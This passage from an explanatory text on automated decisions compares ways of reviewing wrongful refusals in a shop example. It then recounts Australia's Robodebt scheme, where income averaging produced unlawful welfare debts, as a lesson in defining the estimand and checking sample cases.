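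Reviewing only the refusals that customers contest is cheaper. If 60% of the wrongly refused customers object, along with 200 of the others, the shop pays for about 231 reviews, or 1,155 euros, and corrects 31 errors. The other 20 wrongly refused customers get nothing, and they may well be people who write less confidently or have less time. The 100 euros in these calculations is only the shop's loss. The threshold formula leaves out the customer's loss unless the shop adds it, and for a benefit payment or a job that loss could be far larger than the operator's.

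### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015, the Australian government used software to look for welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office had figures for whole years. The software therefore divided a person's income by the number of fortnights that income was supposed to cover and compared the average with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would average the yearly total of 26,000 dollars to 1,000 per fortnight, treat that as unreported income in every fortnight on benefits, and calculate a debt. People who disputed the debt often had to find payslips that were several years old. Previously, staff normally investigated such discrepancies themselves, for instance by asking the employer.

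In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

Robodebt used no machine learning and produced no probabilities. The software calculated a person's average fortnightly income, but the law depended on their income in a particular fortnight, so even an exact average could be the wrong quantity. Officials had not written down the quantity they needed to estimate (the estimand) or checked that their data could measure it. If staff had decided a few hundred randomly chosen cases from payslips, without seeing the software's result, they would have found the mistake before sending any letters.
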